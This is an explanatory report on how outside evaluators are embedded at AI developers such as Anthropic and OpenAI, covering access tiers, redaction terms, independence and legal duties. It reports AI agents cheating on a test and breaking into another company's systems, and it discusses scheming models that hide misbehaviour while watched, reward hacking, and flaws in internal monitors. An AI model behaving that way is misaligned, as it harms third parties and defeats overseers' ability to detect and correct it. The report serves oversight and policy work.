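Hardware signatures and cryptographic proofs can show which weights produced an answer, but not how the developer trained those weights or why it decided to release them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can investigate both. The evaluator gets a desk, a company computer and some of the records and tools that staff use, and can follow a model from training to release. The evaluator could also check the identity premise without cryptography, by looking up whether the company launched the same checkpoint that was tested.

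Developers had shown outsiders internal material before. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model, and could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

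Pressure for deeper access grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

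### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Some of the worst harm could happen before release. Companies use new models internally, often long before customers can, and a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. This is hard to dispute after July. But it concerns a different system from the one the public uses, so it doesn't make a test of the final checkpoint less informative about the product. For example, a good test just before release can still show whether a chatbot will help write malicious code.

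The second premise is that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo's examples are whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds when a model does something worrying. Evaluators can't learn these things by sending prompts to an API. This premise does apply to the product, since its safety depends partly on monitoring that customers never see.

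The third is evaluation awareness. Embedding evaluators doesn't stop a model from recognising tests. It helps only if training records or internal use reveal something that tests of the finished model miss.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had defended that further step in July. It argues that a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can escape a good test of the final checkpoint only if it chooses when to misbehave well enough to do nothing alarming while anyone is watching. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for people to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

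Earlier checkpoints are useful if the model was once clumsier at scheming or easier to read. Apollo thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain. It accepts that scheming might emerge in a form nobody could detect at any stage, and then inspecting the training run wouldn't help. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so even with perfect access, evaluators don't know exactly what to look for. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, because it intends to carry out these assessments itself.

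It describes three kinds of inspection. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test versions saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or let them query the checkpoints and follow up on what they find. In data inspections, outsiders examine the examples, tasks and reward signals that shaped the model. Process reviews cover the developer's decisions, such as what staff noticed during training and how they responded.

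Process reviews can reveal problems that no test of the finished model would. Suppose that halfway through training, a model's written reasoning often mentions pleasing whoever grades it. The developer adds examples with more wholesome reasoning, and the remarks disappear. An evaluator who tests only the final checkpoint sees no such remarks and is reassured, while one with the training log knows that the developer removed the warning sign and may not have removed its cause. Apollo points out that each such fix can be sensible, but many of them together amount to training the model to look good.

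Unlike long tests before release, training-run assessments don't delay the launch, because they can run while training continues. But nearly everything they examine differs from what customers will get. An alarming result from an intermediate checkpoint may come from a fault that later training fixed, as Anthropic argued about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. To draw any conclusion about the product, the evaluator has to trace what happened between that checkpoint and the release.

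### What embedding can add to each premise

| Premise | What an embedded evaluator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Whether test questions got into the training data, and whether the company's own tests measure what it claims | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Identity | Which checkpoint evaluators tested and which one the company launched | Whether every server runs the launched version correctly |
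| Configuration | The prompts, filters, tools and routing planned for launch | How other companies set up the model on their own platforms |
| Conduct | How the model behaved during training and in staff's everyday work | How it behaves with the public, if customer data are off limits |
| Persistence | Changes made while the evaluator is there | Changes made after the evaluator leaves |

Embedding can provide its strongest evidence on identity, because the company already knows the definite answer. It also provides evidence on conduct that ordinary testers lack. When employees use an unreleased model to write software, logs record what it does in real work, outside any test. But employees and customers make different requests, so internal logs that show no problems are weak evidence of, say, how the model treats a teenager in distress.

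Embedded evaluators can check whether their results still hold only while their placement lasts. A team that leaves after six weeks can't follow UK AISI's suggestion to test at intervals across a system's life, including after major changes such as a new web search tool or a fine-tuning service.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public can't see some evidence about safety because it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions along with whatever evidence they can.

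The access comes in three tiers, which are unrelated to the levels AL1 to AL3. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

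METR's six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

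Anthropic compares this to the resident examiners that supervisors place inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can compel a bank to cooperate, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

Anthropic's other arrangements also fall short of its own criteria. It lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions as one of four things that evaluators of frontier models need, but first-tier evaluators need its approval to publish. That may be acceptable for a pilot, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. Until then, a reader of a first-tier report can't tell whether Anthropic held back an unfavourable finding.

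### OpenAI's agreements

A year earlier, OpenAI's terms were much stricter. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require evaluators to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. They treat both the contract's terms and outputs from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

OpenAI piloted a form of embedding between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report,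 and a broad summary was published. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI later said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Their findings therefore described the monitoring system as it was in July, and the public had only OpenAI's account of its condition after that.

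OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four new agreements on 16 November. They differ a good deal from one another.

Apollo Research has the broadest published plan. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Their work follows four claims from Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which says a developer must be able to make all four with confidence before it can safely continue. The claims are that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

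METR plans two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The second will examine the monitors, though the agreement to do it was only preliminary when OpenAI announced it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

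Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* publishes the terms and says they aren't comparable to employee-like access. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

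Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the work isn't designed to give the public an independent assessment.

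The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Began by mid-October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
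| Talking to staff | Much as with a colleague | Approved staff; conversations with others go through OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access; Transluce can ask for more |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
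| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether it thinks redactions were justified | How redactions and missing evidence affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how limits affected its conclusions |

Under an unusual term in Apollo's agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored a warning during training. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay and from one employee's mistake, but readers may learn that an important question has no confirmed answer without learning what the engineer said.

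Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results on such models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. If the worst behaviour turns up in an internal model, the public won't know about it. This is a serious gap because the Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's internal agents.

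### Does anyone confirm which version was released?

Transluce's published terms contain no clause that lets it confirm whether customers later receive the model it tested. It can write only about released models, so its findings will at least concern those. But it will have privileged access to them, including their raw reasoning, and OpenAI could change a filter or system prompt without affecting the agreement.

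Apollo, METR and Goodfire will study other questions in their work at OpenAI. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions and monitoring systems. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from one training run and read transcripts and monitoring records from it. These materials can show how a model developed, but METR or Apollo would also need the launch configuration to link that model to the product, and neither list includes it.

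METR is better placed at Anthropic, because none of the three excluded categories would stop it from asking which checkpoint the company released and checking the record. But the right to check doesn't oblige METR to do so, and a customer can't rely on the check unless METR publishes the result.

Testing a late version makes the results more likely to hold for the deployed model but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the "final launch candidate models". A launch candidate is much closer to the product than the checkpoints ARC had for GPT-4, but it may still differ from the released version if the developer finds a problem in the last few days before release.

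Keeping better records would solve part of this. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, describes a hypothetical evaluator who discovers, three months after a test, that the harness had the wrong settings. The client then needs to know whether its own runs used them. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a record of the version and configuration that ran. When Anthropic had to look back for a similar reason, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems.

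An embedding agreement could also require the developer to show the evaluator, on release day, the hash of the launched weights and the version numbers of the prompt and filters. The evaluator could then publish whether they matched the tested ones. A yes-or-no answer reveals no trade secrets, so this would be much easier to grant than most of the access evaluators already have.

### Secrets and security

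Developers worry more about secrecy with embedded evaluators than in ordinary testing. Apollo's July essay distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but an evaluator who learns about an algorithm will still remember it after leaving. Non-disclosure agreements are the usual protection, and OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

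An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, competitors would like to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research, and so would anyone worried about losing control of the technology.

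*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's claims about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up the research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR needed access to the private report to discover this, and the right to publish to tell anyone. Brinsa still objects that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

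In October, METR proposed conditions for this kind of work. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should be open about redactions and the limits of their access. Ideally, METR wants evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. Private interviews matter because staff may not describe a mistake candidly in front of a manager. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI permits conversations but controls whom Apollo approaches and which statements it can publish.

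### The argument over Altman's promise

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly compare them with Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to speak to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator who can ask only approved people about agreed topics is likely to miss a problem that neither side anticipated when writing the agreement.

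Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had since dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety. He knows the arrangements well but, having recently been dismissed, may not be neutral. Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI's control over the assessors, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing the company over copyright.

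OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not employee-like, and it has no obvious reason to understate that access. The assessments may still be worth having. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable topics, and nobody required it to choose any. Apollo can now explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do after the summer pilot.

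### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI can also screen the individual staff that Transluce sends, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer, even if nobody asks it to.

Payment from a developer creates a similar incentive. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one developer's goodwill. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

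Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture fits that standard less well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the people who run the joint business group would still have reason to dislike a damning report.

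Paying an evaluator doesn't make its findings false, and evaluators need funding. If all developers contributed to a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, evaluators would have less incentive to please the developers they test. None of the agreements described here works that way.

### From access to evidence

An evaluator with access to every record still has to find the important ones. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

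Longer placements reduce this problem without removing it. Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them. If they spent eight hours a day reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would read about 24,000. If they found no misconduct in a random sample of that size, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it occurred in fewer than about 1 in 8,000 transcripts, provided that they could recognise it. A large training run may produce millions of transcripts, so hundreds of cases could remain. Evaluators therefore depend on searches, automated monitors and tips from staff. Limits on interviews make misconduct harder to find, since employees can point evaluators to transcripts that show it.

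Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. This is a good way to use access to gather evidence, because it establishes in advance which claims a finding would support or undermine. However, it gives the developer some influence over the questions. If OpenAI never claims that the released model is the one tested, for example, evaluators have no such claim to check. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

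### What laws and standards require

All these arrangements are voluntary. Laws and formal standards add some duties, but most of these duties apply to the model or the company more than to the complete product.

| Rule | Legal force | What outsiders get | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act | Appropriate access for external evaluators, with exemptions | Mainly the model, with some attention to the system around it |
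| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | Binding | Access for the European Commission or experts it appoints | The model |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Binding | A published account of outside evaluators' involvement, with no right of access | The model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A promise of independent auditors or evaluators | The company's safety controls |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | A common basis for describing the conditions of an evaluation | Whatever the evaluator tests |

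The Code of Practice leaves the meaning of appropriate access open to dispute and doesn't give any particular evaluator a right of access. Its retesting rules extend to new tools and integrations, so it covers part of the served system. Its exemptions are for models that qualify as similarly safe.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power closest to a bank examiner's. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission uses the public API, it will in practice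 test the served system as well. However, the power is meant for investigating a concern and doesn't put anyone inside the company while it trains a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report how far third parties took part in assessing catastrophic risks when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer can comply by reporting that outsiders did very little. The state may also obtain internal records through a lawsuit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but only those relevant to the case and usually long after the events.

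The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, has no such force. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for that commitment. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the same agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, which suggests that the Accord requires little.

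AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A standard like this makes agreements easier to compare, though it can't give evaluators access to a company's records. It would also be a good place to require evaluators to state whether they confirmed the released version.
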